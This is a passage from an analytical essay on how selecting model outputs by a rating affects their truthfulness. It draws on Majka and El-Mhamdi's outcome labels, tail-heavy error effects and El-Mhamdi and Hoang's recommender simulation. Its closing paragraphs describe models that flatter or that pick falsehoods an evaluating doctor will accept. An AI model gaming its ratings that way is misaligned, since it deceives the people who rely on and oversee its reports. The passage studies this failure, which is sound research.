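Purely random, normally distributed errors give the benign outcome, which answers much of the complaint about the regressional category. Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the errors to depend on the goal. For reports rated above a high cut-off m, with normal distributions,

expected truth score ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

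where a is the variance of the truth scores, b the variance of the errors and c the covariance between them. The sum a + c is the covariance between rating and truth. So if the ratings have any positive correlation with truth, stricter selection keeps making the reports truer on average, even if the doctor tends to overrate false ones.

With heavy-tailed errors, this dependence can be disastrous. In their example, the largest errors tend to fall on the worst cases, and the expected value of the goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where m is the cut-off and a larger k means a lighter tail. Doubling the cut-off divides the expected value by 4 if k is 3 and by 16 if k is 5. Lighter tails therefore do more harm in this example, although the usual warning is about heavy tails.

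These outcomes measure how much truthfulness the developer stands to lose, which the four mechanisms leave out. A model that praises every question and a model that writes whatever the doctor believes both show causal effects, but only the second becomes less truthful. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, an algorithm recommended content to a user whose tastes drifted towards whatever it had shown before, and the metric underestimated this drift. The metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across the possible settings, but the setting that scored highest on the metric achieved only 986 on the goal, when 56,539 was possible. The outcome was very harmful, and the mechanism was causal because the recommendations changed the user.

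One weakness of the outcome labels is that they describe the limit of ever stricter selection, not the change from where the developer started. In the yes-or-no example, the share of true reports is 90% with one draft and approaches 80% as the number of drafts grows. This counts as weak under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition, because 80% is well above the minimum, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang would presumably call it strong, because the extra selection does harm. But a developer who stops at two drafts does better than with one and never reaches the limit.

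The outcomes also don't show why truthfulness fell or whether the model knew better. Majka and El-Mhamdi say they considered no adversarial players. Two models could get the same label but need different remedies. Both could fall from 92% true reports to 66%, one because its reports had moved into statistics that neither it nor the doctor understood, and the other because it picked falsehoods it expected her to accept.
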